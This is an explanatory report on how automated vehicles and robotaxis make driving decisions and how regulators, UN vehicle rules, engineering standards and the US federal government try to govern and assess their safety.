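# Governing the driving decisions of automated vehicles in cities

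## What does a driverless car decide, and who has a say?

An automated vehicle is one that can do all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. The hardware and software that does the driving is its automated driving system, or ADS. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers without a driver. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported that, after many years of promises, robotaxis had arrived by August 2026, but only in some cities.

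On each trip, the ADS makes decisions that a taxi driver used to make, such as when to brake, whom to let through and whether there is room to squeeze past a parked lorry. Companies build and train the software. Governments, standards bodies, courts and insurers each control only part of what those companies may put on the road.

### Levels, operating domains and where robotaxis run

The engineering society SAE classifies vehicles by how much of the driving they do, on a scale summarised in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019). At Levels 1 and 2 a person drives, with help from features such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 3 the vehicle steers, accelerates and monitors the road, but a human driver must occasionally take back control. At Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle does all the driving. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) describes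 Level 4 as full self-driving under specific scenarios and conditions, and Level 5 as full self-driving everywhere. It places the leading robotaxis at Level 4, still far from Level 5.

The industry calls those "specific conditions" the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. It covers the places, speeds, weather and times in which an ADS is designed to drive. For example, on 2 December 2026 Motional, which Hyundai controls, took the safety drivers out of its cars on the Uber app in Las Vegas. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) lists pick-up points on the Strip, downtown and at one shopping area, with no airport trips yet. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, does serve the airport in San Antonio, according to its *From the road* (2026).

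Companies can expand or shrink their operating domains. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was making the whole addition within one week in October. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and brought them back only at the end of July, more than two months later, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The operating domain can also be smaller than the area a permit covers. In August the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, approved Waymo for 18 counties, and Waymo said that it would expand across them gradually.

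Waymo is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with its service at the start of September. Two weeks later, 설 (2026), in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, counted 15 and reported more than 500,000 rides a week. In Las Vegas, Motional competes with Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. In China, Deng and He found that Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were running large programmes in January 2026 in cities including Wuhan, Chongqing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, and Apollo Go alone had given 17 million rides by November 2025. WeRide also runs driverless cars with Uber in Abu Dhabi. Other places are still at the testing stage. Waymo plans to open in Tokyo in 2027, and Baidu is testing in London and aims to open there the same year. Waymo is also mapping and testing in a German city with specialist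 drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

### Passing a double-parked van

A delivery van has stopped with its hazard lights on in a city street with one lane each way and a solid centre line, and a cyclist is coming the other way. The classic ADS handles this with a chain of separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives their usual order as sensing and mapping, then prediction, planning and control.

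Perception turns sensor readings into a list of things, such as a stationary van, an approaching cyclist and a solid line. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures shape and distance, and radar tracks speed. A stored map supplies the lanes. Mistakes in the list carry through to the later stages. If the software labels the van as a car waiting in a queue, the robotaxi will sit behind it until somebody intervenes, even though the later stages are working correctly. Lim and Taeihagh name an error passed on from perception as a contributor to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016.

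In the prediction step, the car forecasts where everything around it will be over the next several seconds. The van will probably stay put, though its driver may step out from behind it. The cyclist will probably keep the same speed and direction.

Lim and Taeihagh describe three layers of planning. Mission planning picks the route, behavioural planning picks the manoeuvre (such as waiting or going round an obstacle), and motion planning works out the steps to carry it out. Suppose a car must spend 30 metres in the oncoming lane to pass a van blocking its lane. At 5 metres per second, this takes six seconds, during which an oncoming cyclist at the same speed also covers 30 metres. If she starts 60 metres away, they meet head-on just as the car should be pulling back in. If she starts 80 metres away, 20 metres remain between them, which they would close in two seconds. Whether the car treats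 two seconds as enough depends on a threshold that either someone at the company chose or a neural network learned from examples of driving.

Traffic codes commonly forbid drivers to cross a solid line except to get around an obstruction. The meaning of words such as "obstruction" and "safe" changes from scene to scene, which Lim and Taeihagh give as one reason written rules are hard to program.

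The control stage turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The whole chain then repeats many times a second as the cyclist gets closer.

### Written rules and learned models

Engineers used to write much of this chain by hand. Machine learning reached perception first, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the classical arrangement as AI for perception and rules for planning. The leading companies have largely dropped that division. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slower model that handles both images and language helps with unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is technically clear. A third component takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's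 own path. In the van example, trained networks would therefore produce both the forecast for the cyclist and the path round the van.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so it is not simply the highway code in software form.

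Some rivals go further and build a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi. Tesla scrapped its modular system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that modules were "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Nobody has a formula, for instance, for how long a car should wait before going round the van, or how close to a cyclist is rude rather than dangerous, but millions of examples of human driving contain some sort of answer.

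A single network is harder to inspect than a modular system. If the robotaxi pulls out and the cyclist has to brake hard, an investigator can go through a modular system's records stage by stage. If the cyclist is missing from the object list, perception failed. If she is on the list but the system forecast that she would slow down, prediction failed. If the forecast was right and the gap was too small, planning failed. A single network may leave no such records. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that engineers lose the interfaces that let them test each module, and end up retraining the network on new data, "guided mainly by best guesses".

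In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the research, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the objection more carefully. Many learned systems called "end-to-end" keep internal maps and object lists that engineers can inspect. But when one training process has shaped the entire system, it is hard to locate the source of a failure. A system can also list the objects around it correctly and still choose an unsafe action. If it explains itself in words, the explanation may have little to do with how it chose its path. Guan, Liu and colleagues add that most public research offers better benchmark scores but few formal guarantees.

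Motzkus and Bernhard trained a second, simpler network to break the internal signals of end-to-end driving models into separate concepts that a person can recognise. When they suppressed concepts associated with bad driving, the models scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and obeying traffic lights, without any retraining. This is good evidence that some of the decision logic can be recovered, but better benchmark scores are far from an explanation of why a particular car pulled out in front of a particular cyclist.

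Waymo says pure end-to-end systems fall below its safety bar at the scale it operates. It has an interest in that view. As Axios notes, the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt also favour the company with the longest record, and fast progress in AI could still prove it wrong. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a middle way, which would train the system's parts together and keep readable interfaces between them.

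Waymo adds a rule-checker to its learned planner. Guan and colleagues warn that such a checker makes the vehicle freeze if it is too strict and filters out almost nothing if it is too loose. A checker that never let the robotaxi cross the solid line would keep it behind the van until the delivery was over.

### Stopping, calling for help and running the fleet

Besides making moment-to-moment driving decisions, an ADS must decide when to stop driving. When it cannot continue safely, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stopped and stable state. A stopped car can itself be a hazard, and a robotaxi that halts behind a double-parked van adds a second obstruction to the lane.

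The ADS can also call for remote assistance from staff who advise or direct a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation. In the van example, a worker might look at the camera feed, see that the van's driver has gone into a building, and approve a path over the line. The worker, who may be in another city, has then made the decision that matters under traffic law, and the ADS has carried it out. In remote driving, by contrast, the person does the steering. *Self-driving & robotaxis*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, summarises a CNBC report that Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that staff drive the company's Cybercabs remotely when the cars get stuck. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on the spot could drive it in the usual way.

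According to Hubbard's figures, which use data published by California's regulator, Waymo had 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides and 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter even though rides fell by 3%. The need for help therefore seems to depend on the distance driven, whether or not the car is carrying a passenger.

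Driverless cars often travel without passengers. In one quarter, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, and 47.9% of them, or about 16 million, were without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. These empty miles result from fleet decisions about how many cars to send out, which streets they take and where they wait for the next customer. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that Waymo was positioning cars for new territory, or that the freeway pause had left them badly distributed, but says the data are not enough to determine the cause. Fleet decisions rarely come up in arguments about how an automated driving system drives, but they may matter as much to a city, since an empty car takes up road space however well it drives.

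### The smart city and the 2019 review

Much of the early writing on these questions came out of research on the "smart city", an idea that attracted rapidly growing interest after 2010. Lim and Taeihagh define a smart city as one that uses information and communication technology, with data from connected sensors and devices, to improve its economic competitiveness, standard of living and efficiency. Automated vehicles were expected to play a central part, exchanging information with each other and with the roads. Critics objected that the idea relied too heavily on technology, and that a city is smart only if the technology also serves social and environmental ends. Connected roads have played a smaller part than their advocates expected, at least in Waymo's case. In its two accounts of its system, Waymo lists cameras, lidar, radar and its own maps, but no data from traffic lights or roadside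 equipment.

Lim and Taeihagh's review covered the literature from 2000 onwards and sorted the problems of algorithmic decisions in automated vehicles into ethical and technical ones, an outline that later work still follows. The ethical problems were bias, where data or design choices put more risk on some people than others; the choice of principles for allocating that risk; and perverse incentives. For example, damages in American product liability cases can depend on the income a victim's dependents lose, so a manufacturer could in theory pay less by making its cars drive more carefully in rich districts. The technical problems concerned perception, decision-making, control and testing. On testing, it noted that proving safety through road tests alone would take an impractical number of miles, that existing safety standards assumed engineers could write down every requirement in advance,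 and that a learning system might behave differently in two nearly identical tests.

Parts of the review are now out of date. According to the review, most control algorithms had run only in simulation, and it was doubtful whether lidar could recognise people who moved unexpectedly. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The review barely covers remote assistance or empty miles because there were no large driverless fleets in 2019. The concerns it raised about opacity and testing have become more pressing with the move to end-to-end networks. It also called for mechanisms to hold companies accountable for their algorithms, a job that now falls to a patchwork of bodies.

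### Who governs what

| Body | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle rules | Common technical requirements that countries can adopt into their own law | European approval of vehicle designs before sale |
| National regulators | Vehicle safety and, in some countries, permission to run without a driver | Germany's 2021 law allowing Level 4 in specified areas; Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Deng and He) |
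| States or provinces | In the US, testing, deployment and commercial passenger service | California's 2022 approval of driverless passenger service (Deng and He) |
| Cities | Streets and kerbs; further powers vary widely by country | Shenzhen's 2025 citywide permit for Pony.ai (Deng and He) |
| Standards bodies | Shared vocabulary and engineering methods, voluntary unless a law adopts them | SAE levels; ISO 26262 on system safety |
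| Courts | Who pays, or faces punishment, after harm | Product liability claims against a manufacturer |
| Insurers | The price and terms of cover, and the handling of claims | Cover for a robotaxi fleet |

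## What proof of safety can a regulator demand?

Somebody has usually decided that an automated driving system (ADS) is safe enough to drive before a city argues about where robotaxis may stop or a court considers who pays for a crash. For most parts of a car, regulators judge safety with a pass-or-fail test. An ADS needs more than that, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two texts that set out what its maker should have to show.

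### Why a pass mark works for brakes

Under the US federal brake standard, FMVSS 135, a car with cold brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The standard has governed cars and light trucks since 1995, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It has lasted because stopping is much the same task on every street as on the test track, and because the brakes on production cars behave like those on the car tested.

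Driving has no such test. For example, when a car makes an unprotected left turn in a country that drives on the right, the light is green but there is no arrow, so the car must cross the oncoming lane and then the pedestrian crossing on the side street. A regulator might want to test this on a track with ten oncoming speeds, ten distances, ten moments at which a pedestrian steps out, five walking speeds, four kinds of light, three road surfaces and five positions for a parked lorry that hides part of the crossing. That makes 300,000 combinations, which would take about seven months at one a minute, day and night. Adding a second pedestrian, with a separate starting moment and walking speed, raises the total to 15 million and the time to 28 years. Neither total includes cyclists or dogs. In May 2026, experts drafting the UN rules discussed whether to count animals as road users, and some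 questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Passing a short, fixed list of tests is limited proof of safety. If engineers know the twenty test scenes in advance, they can tune the software until it passes all of them, and a learned model may still handle a twenty-first badly. Unlike a brake disc, the software also keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Retraining a network to fix its merging can also change how it turns left, so a pass from last month is weak evidence about the version on the road today.

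Regulators have responded by asking for an argument that the vehicle is safe, as well as tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already supplemented its tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation. When Japan's representative presented the UN drafts in March 2026, he said they rely more on company processes, a safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail criteria.

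### A safety case for one left turn

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Offshore oil platforms and military aircraft had safety cases long before cars did.

A company might write a safety case for the left turn. Its top claim would be that, on streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day or night, in dry or wet weather but not in snow, the automated driving system turns left across a crossing without unreasonable risk to anyone. These conditions are the operating domain. If it snows, the claim no longer covers the car and the company has to keep it off the road.

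To make the argument, engineers list what could go wrong. The ADS could misjudge an oncoming car, miss a person on the crossing, or suffer a fault halfway through. The top claim follows if the list is complete and the company has all three hazards under control.

The robotaxi must travel 15 metres to clear the oncoming lane, which takes three seconds at 5 metres per second. The engineers add a margin of two seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in those five seconds, so they program the ADS to turn only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 70 metres away. As evidence, they offer simulations, several hundred track runs against a dummy car, and records of 600,000 such turns on public roads without a collision. To address the risk of hitting a pedestrian, they show that the ADS detects moving dummies on a track and people in recorded street scenes early enough to stop.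 To address faults, they cut power to a sensor or a brake circuit mid-turn and show that the backup takes over.

A good reviewer would challenge several parts of this case, starting with its assumption that oncoming drivers obey the speed limit. At 65 km/h, a car covers 70 metres in 3.9 seconds, which cuts the two-second margin to less than one second.

The road record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 600,000 turns without a collision, that limit is 5 collisions per million turns. A fleet making 20,000 of these turns a day could have a collision every ten days and still be consistent with the record. If only the last 200,000 turns used the current software, the limit rises to 15 per million, unless the company can argue separately that its updates did not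 change how the vehicles turn.

The most serious flaw comes from combining two claims that are each true. Suppose the robotaxi starts to turn with 70 metres clear, and a pedestrian then steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi stops for her, as stated in the second claim, but it is now blocking the oncoming lane with another car less than five seconds away. The three-second figure holds only if the robotaxi keeps moving. Testing oncoming cars and pedestrians separately would never have revealed this.

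The company could answer these objections by requiring 90 metres of clear road, to allow for speeding, and by holding the car back until the crossing is clear too. The robotaxi would then wait longer, and impatient drivers behind it might pull out around it. A safety case cannot remove that trade-off, but it lets others see and challenge the company's assumptions.

### Two UN texts and their legal force

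On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations, which meets at the UN in Geneva, adopted matching rules for automated driving systems (ADS). It held two votes because the rules fall under two treaties with different members. The rules are Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, from document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, and UN Regulation No. 185, from document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.

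| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Members include | United States, Canada, China | EU countries, Britain, Japan |
| Legal effect | Each country decides how to put the rules into its own law | Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals |
| Fits with | Self-certification or type approval | Type approval |
| Takes effect | When a country adopts it; no common date | Late January 2027, unless too many parties object |

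Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker may sell the vehicle. Under self-certification, as in the United States, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes these as two legal routes for one technical standard.

According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted, and the vote was unanimous. A vehicle from one of these countries can then be sold in the others without further controls. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the global technical regulation (GTR), which does not provide for mutual recognition.

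The GTR also leaves governments considerable discretion. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, explains that each party should start a process to adopt some or all of the text in its own rules. A country that then concludes it cannot do so sends written notice of the reason. The American vote in favour therefore put no new duty on any American company. China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the GTR draft with more detailed provisions.

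UN Regulation 185 has a firmer timetable. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) do so, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. A single country can also opt out. As of early December 2026, neither text yet bound manufacturers.

Traffic rules differ between countries, so approving a vehicle does not establish that its driving complies with local law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for UN Regulation 185 would require an authority to notify its counterparts at least 30 days before granting an approval that covers their territory. The associations of carmakers and suppliers opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share documents during the process.

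### What the maker has to show

The most detailed public argument about the wording came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers selling in the United States. It reviewed the January 2026 draft of the GTR paragraph by paragraph, supporting adoption but objecting to much of the detail. The draft's general requirement is that an ADS drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The ADS must also be free of unreasonable risk, obey traffic rules, and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Under one paragraph, its driving "shall not cause collisions".

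The carmakers called that last rule unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other people do unpredictable things. A guidance proposal from SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would in practice make the ban on causing collisions mainly a duty to investigate them. If the ADS collided with something during testing, the maker would have to find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval that it had fixed the problem. After launch, collisions would go through the monitoring system.

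Auditors also examine the company itself. It needs a safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to find, assess and control risk throughout a product's life. These cover the company's safety policy, who is responsible for what, how it manages suppliers and how it trains staff. In the left-turn example, auditors would ask how the company would learn that drivers on a certain road usually speed, and who would then have to change the 70-metre rule.

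An audit can still be shallow, confirming that a company has a training plan without establishing whether anybody is competent. In July 2026, drafters working on the UN guidance proposed dropping the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the replacement text focuses on whether training plans exist and are maintained.

To assess the vehicle, the texts combine virtual, track and road testing. Simulation can run hundreds of thousands of left turns, which no track could. Track tests let engineers stage dangerous situations safely and check whether the simulated car behaves like the real one. Road tests expose the vehicle to situations that nobody thought to simulate. A bad simulator can produce reassuring results, so the maker must show that its tools are credible. A proposed amendment of June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs'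 *ADS* (2026), would require it to document the scope and limits of each tool. The carmakers complained that the January draft covered even the qualifications of individual simulation staff.

The maker chooses the scenarios but must explain how it chose them. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, lists the three methods that the regulatory text calls for. For the left turn, a data-driven method would replay recorded turns, a knowledge-driven one would start from traffic law and expert experience, and a stochastic one would vary speeds and timings at random. The regulatory texts do not specify how many scenarios are enough.

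The authority can also run its own tests. Under the draft guidance, its assessors may use the safety case to choose scenarios, run them in simulation, and test at or beyond the edge of the operating domain. For example, an assessor who had spotted the problem of the car stuck across the oncoming lane could test for it. Each country decides whether to do this testing.

The draft GTR would also require reporting after launch. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three layers: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and a vehicle that needs towing. Carmakers objected that buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a minor knock to a sensor might mean a vehicle needs towing.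 Both objections are fair, but a threshold limited to serious injuries would miss most early warnings.

Near misses could supply such warnings sooner. A European Commission paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, tested simple measures on American driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful, but the data come from human drivers, and the measures might work less well for software that makes different mistakes.

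The texts require a data storage system that logs what the ADS was doing around safety-relevant events, so that investigators have a record when something goes wrong. An amendment drafted in May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the system to keep camera images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after. For the left turn, that would cover the car's decision to go as well as the collision. The January draft gave "authorized entities" access to the data but did not define the term.

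### The engineering standards

Companies could already use published methods to build much of this case. UL 4600, first issued in 2020 by the American standards organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, deals most directly with safety cases. It requires claims, arguments and evidence for the whole system, and gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the company must address or justify leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark. A reviewer could use the lists to ask whether the engineers who designed the left turn had considered wheelchair users.

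The other main documents come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees consist of national delegations with many industry engineers. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, low sun may wash out the camera image and cause the ADS to miss a pedestrian even though every part is working as designed. Engineers must reduce the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for others. The older ISO 26262 covers harm from broken parts.

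ISO 34502, published in 2022, gives a method for deriving test scenarios from things that can disturb a vehicle's perception, the traffic around it or its own control. The method then identifies which of the resulting crashes a competent driver could have prevented. The standard covers only limited-access highways, so a company could follow it fully without testing how its vehicles make left turns in a city.

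ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the parts of a vehicle that rely on AI. Under it, the company would ask whether its training data contained enough people crossing at night in the rain, and how it had dealt with the model's remaining errors. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole ADS at Levels 3 and 4. ISO publishes PAS and TS documents before a field is settled enough for a full international standard.

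None of these standards binds a company by itself. A standard becomes binding when a law requires it or a carmaker writes it into a supplier's contract. A court may also treat it as a sign of what a careful company would have done. The UN guidance mostly uses standards as suggestions. For example, it mentions ISO/IEC 17025 for test laboratories but does not require accreditation. Likewise, anything the A2SCEND consortium in the United States produces would not be binding until a legislature or regulator adopted it.

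The carmakers asked NHTSA to treat compliance with international standards as meeting the matching parts of the GTR, so that engineers would not have to document the same work twice. Consumer Reports argued that a safety case should never excuse a company from current or future federal standards, and that broad judgements of "overall safety" should not replace rules that a regulator can enforce. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted weaker ones.

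The carmakers have a point about duplicated paperwork. But if a regulator accepts an industry standard instead of its own rule, companies that have to comply will have helped write the requirement, and the regulator may have no say when the committee next revises it. The regulator could avoid this by accepting a particular edition of a standard as evidence and keeping the final judgement for itself.

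### Who checks the company's argument?

In a safety case, the company chooses the claim, lists the hazards and selects the evidence, and it has a financial stake in the conclusion. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard, even though the aircraft had a safety case. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case had missed the hazard, that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record, and that the independent adviser had not done its job. A company whose cars have driven many millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

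The main argument for letting a company write its own safety case is that only the company knows how its system works, so the outside check has to come afterwards. The draft GTR required an independent review but, as the carmakers pointed out, did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. They asked to use internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, arguing that outsiders would see trade secrets and that qualified people are scarce. An internal reviewer is less of a worry under UN Regulation 185, where an approval authority also assesses the case, than under American self-certification, where the internal reviewer might be the only one before launch.

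The carmakers asked that their internal safety analyses not be used as admissions in lawsuits. A company that expects a jury to see its list of hazards has a reason to keep the list short. Protecting the analyses in this way would encourage honesty, but it would also deprive injured people of the best record of what the company knew.

Assessors may also lack the skill to judge a case. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth envisaged in the GTR. The carmakers had an interest in making this claim because they were arguing against review before launch, but documents from the UN's working groups partly support it. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in UN Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Drafters expect the guidance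 document to be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation should take effect.

End-to-end networks will be the hardest systems to assess. The left-turn case includes a separate claim that the ADS detects pedestrians, but a single network may keep no object list against which to check that claim. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group identify the problems these systems raise before considering specific requirements. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage their data, models and updates, which would avoid new approval for each model update. That would be practical for regulators, but it would provide less direct evidence of how a particular car drives.

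Countries have begun to share what they know. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October 2026, and the group that maintains both texts must deliver its final amendments by January 2029. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. Even a weak assessor can do some good, because the company has to write down its assumptions, which others can then question.

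### How much risk is unreasonable?

The central test, freedom from unreasonable risk, has no numerical threshold. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case in the global technical regulation (GTR) as an argument that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk and that any remaining risk falls below that level. Draft SAE guidance says a performance problem after launch counts as an unreasonable risk when its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk, which is circular.

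Carmakers wrote that nobody can currently measure the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" and wanted scenario-based metrics instead. Consumer Reports accepted the comparison with human drivers as a starting point but asked NHTSA to clarify how it would measure equivalence.

One argument for omitting the number is that a regulator could not check it before launch. As the left-turn record showed, even 600,000 turns without a collision do not rule out a worrying collision rate, and deaths are far rarer than collisions, so their rate is even harder to check. A single figure could also hide that a system is very safe for its passengers but less safe for pedestrians.

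Numerical standards work better for single situations. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane-keeping, includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 5 metres per second, such a driver needs a little over 7 metres to stop, ignoring the time in which the brakes build up force. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres ahead at that speed has therefore done worse than the model, but the model driver would also hit a pedestrian who stepped out 4 metres ahead.

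The benchmark gives an assessor something to calculate, but it has two weaknesses. A computer may react faster than a person, so an ADS could meet the benchmark despite crashes it was able to avoid. The benchmark also measures reactions but not caution. A careful driver whose view of the crossing was partly blocked by a parked lorry would have slowed down before anyone stepped out.

Under the UN guidance, as revised in July 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers should explain how they determine and apply their safety benchmark. They may use a model driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both, and no approach counts as better than another. Two authorities could therefore accept quite different standards of care, and under the 1958 Agreement a car that satisfies one of them can be sold in the other's country.

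## Who regulates driverless cars in the United States?

No American authority approves a car's design before it goes on sale, so a company planning a robotaxi service does not have to submit a safety case to any federal office. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles and equipment and acts against unsafe ones. The states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. This division long predates robotaxis and assumes that a car and its driver are separate. An automated driving system (ADS) is equipment fitted to a vehicle, but it also does the driver's job, such as deciding whether to stop at a red light.

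### What NHTSA can and cannot stop

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standards do not explicitly address vehicles without a driver. A company can therefore add sensors and a computer to an ordinary car that already meets every standard and put it to work without asking NHTSA for permission. No federal standard covers how the car turns left across traffic or how long it waits behind a parked van.

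NHTSA's main powers apply once vehicles are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes to it, and it can investigate suspected defects and seek recalls. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department believes a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a safety defect. A robotaxi running a red light could therefore lead to both action by the state's police and a federal investigation.

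For years NHTSA has considered how to judge the driving itself. In December 2020 it sought comment on a way to define, assess and manage the safety of automated driving systems (ADS), in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Neither has produced a binding standard for driving, and the guidance NHTSA issued over those years was voluntary.

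On 3 September 2026 the department published *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. It replaces a series of policy statements going back to 2016. Fischer, a lawyer who advises the industry, describes it as a road map that creates no new obligations. Its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and smoother operation across state lines. The department does not expect road owners to build anything special for automated vehicles in the foreseeable future, and the strategy leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged. The most important part of the strategy is the list of rules that NHTSA intends to write, the most ambitious of which would amount to a federal driving test.

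### A federal driving test

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADSs, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks that a vehicle must be able to handle, and set a test for each. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that officials aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

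The first step is an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comment before proposing a rule. At the start of September, NHTSA was still drafting its notice (RIN 2127-AM99) and planned to publish it in October. A proposed rule and a final rule must follow. Even on the agency's own schedule, the first federal test of driving may be two years away.

The law also limits the form of the test. A federal safety standard has to be practicable and objective, and its test procedure must let the manufacturer ensure that the vehicle complies. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That calls for a pass mark like the one for brakes, which is hard to apply to driving.

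Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. An objective test might place a bus with flashing lights on a straight, dry road and require the robotaxi to stop at least six metres short of it. A car that always passed this test might still drive past a bus half hidden by a lorry on a wet hill. Testers could choose the conditions at random, but then no maker could be certain of the result beforehand. A fixed test would at least identify cars that fail to stop in ordinary conditions, which no federal rule does now.

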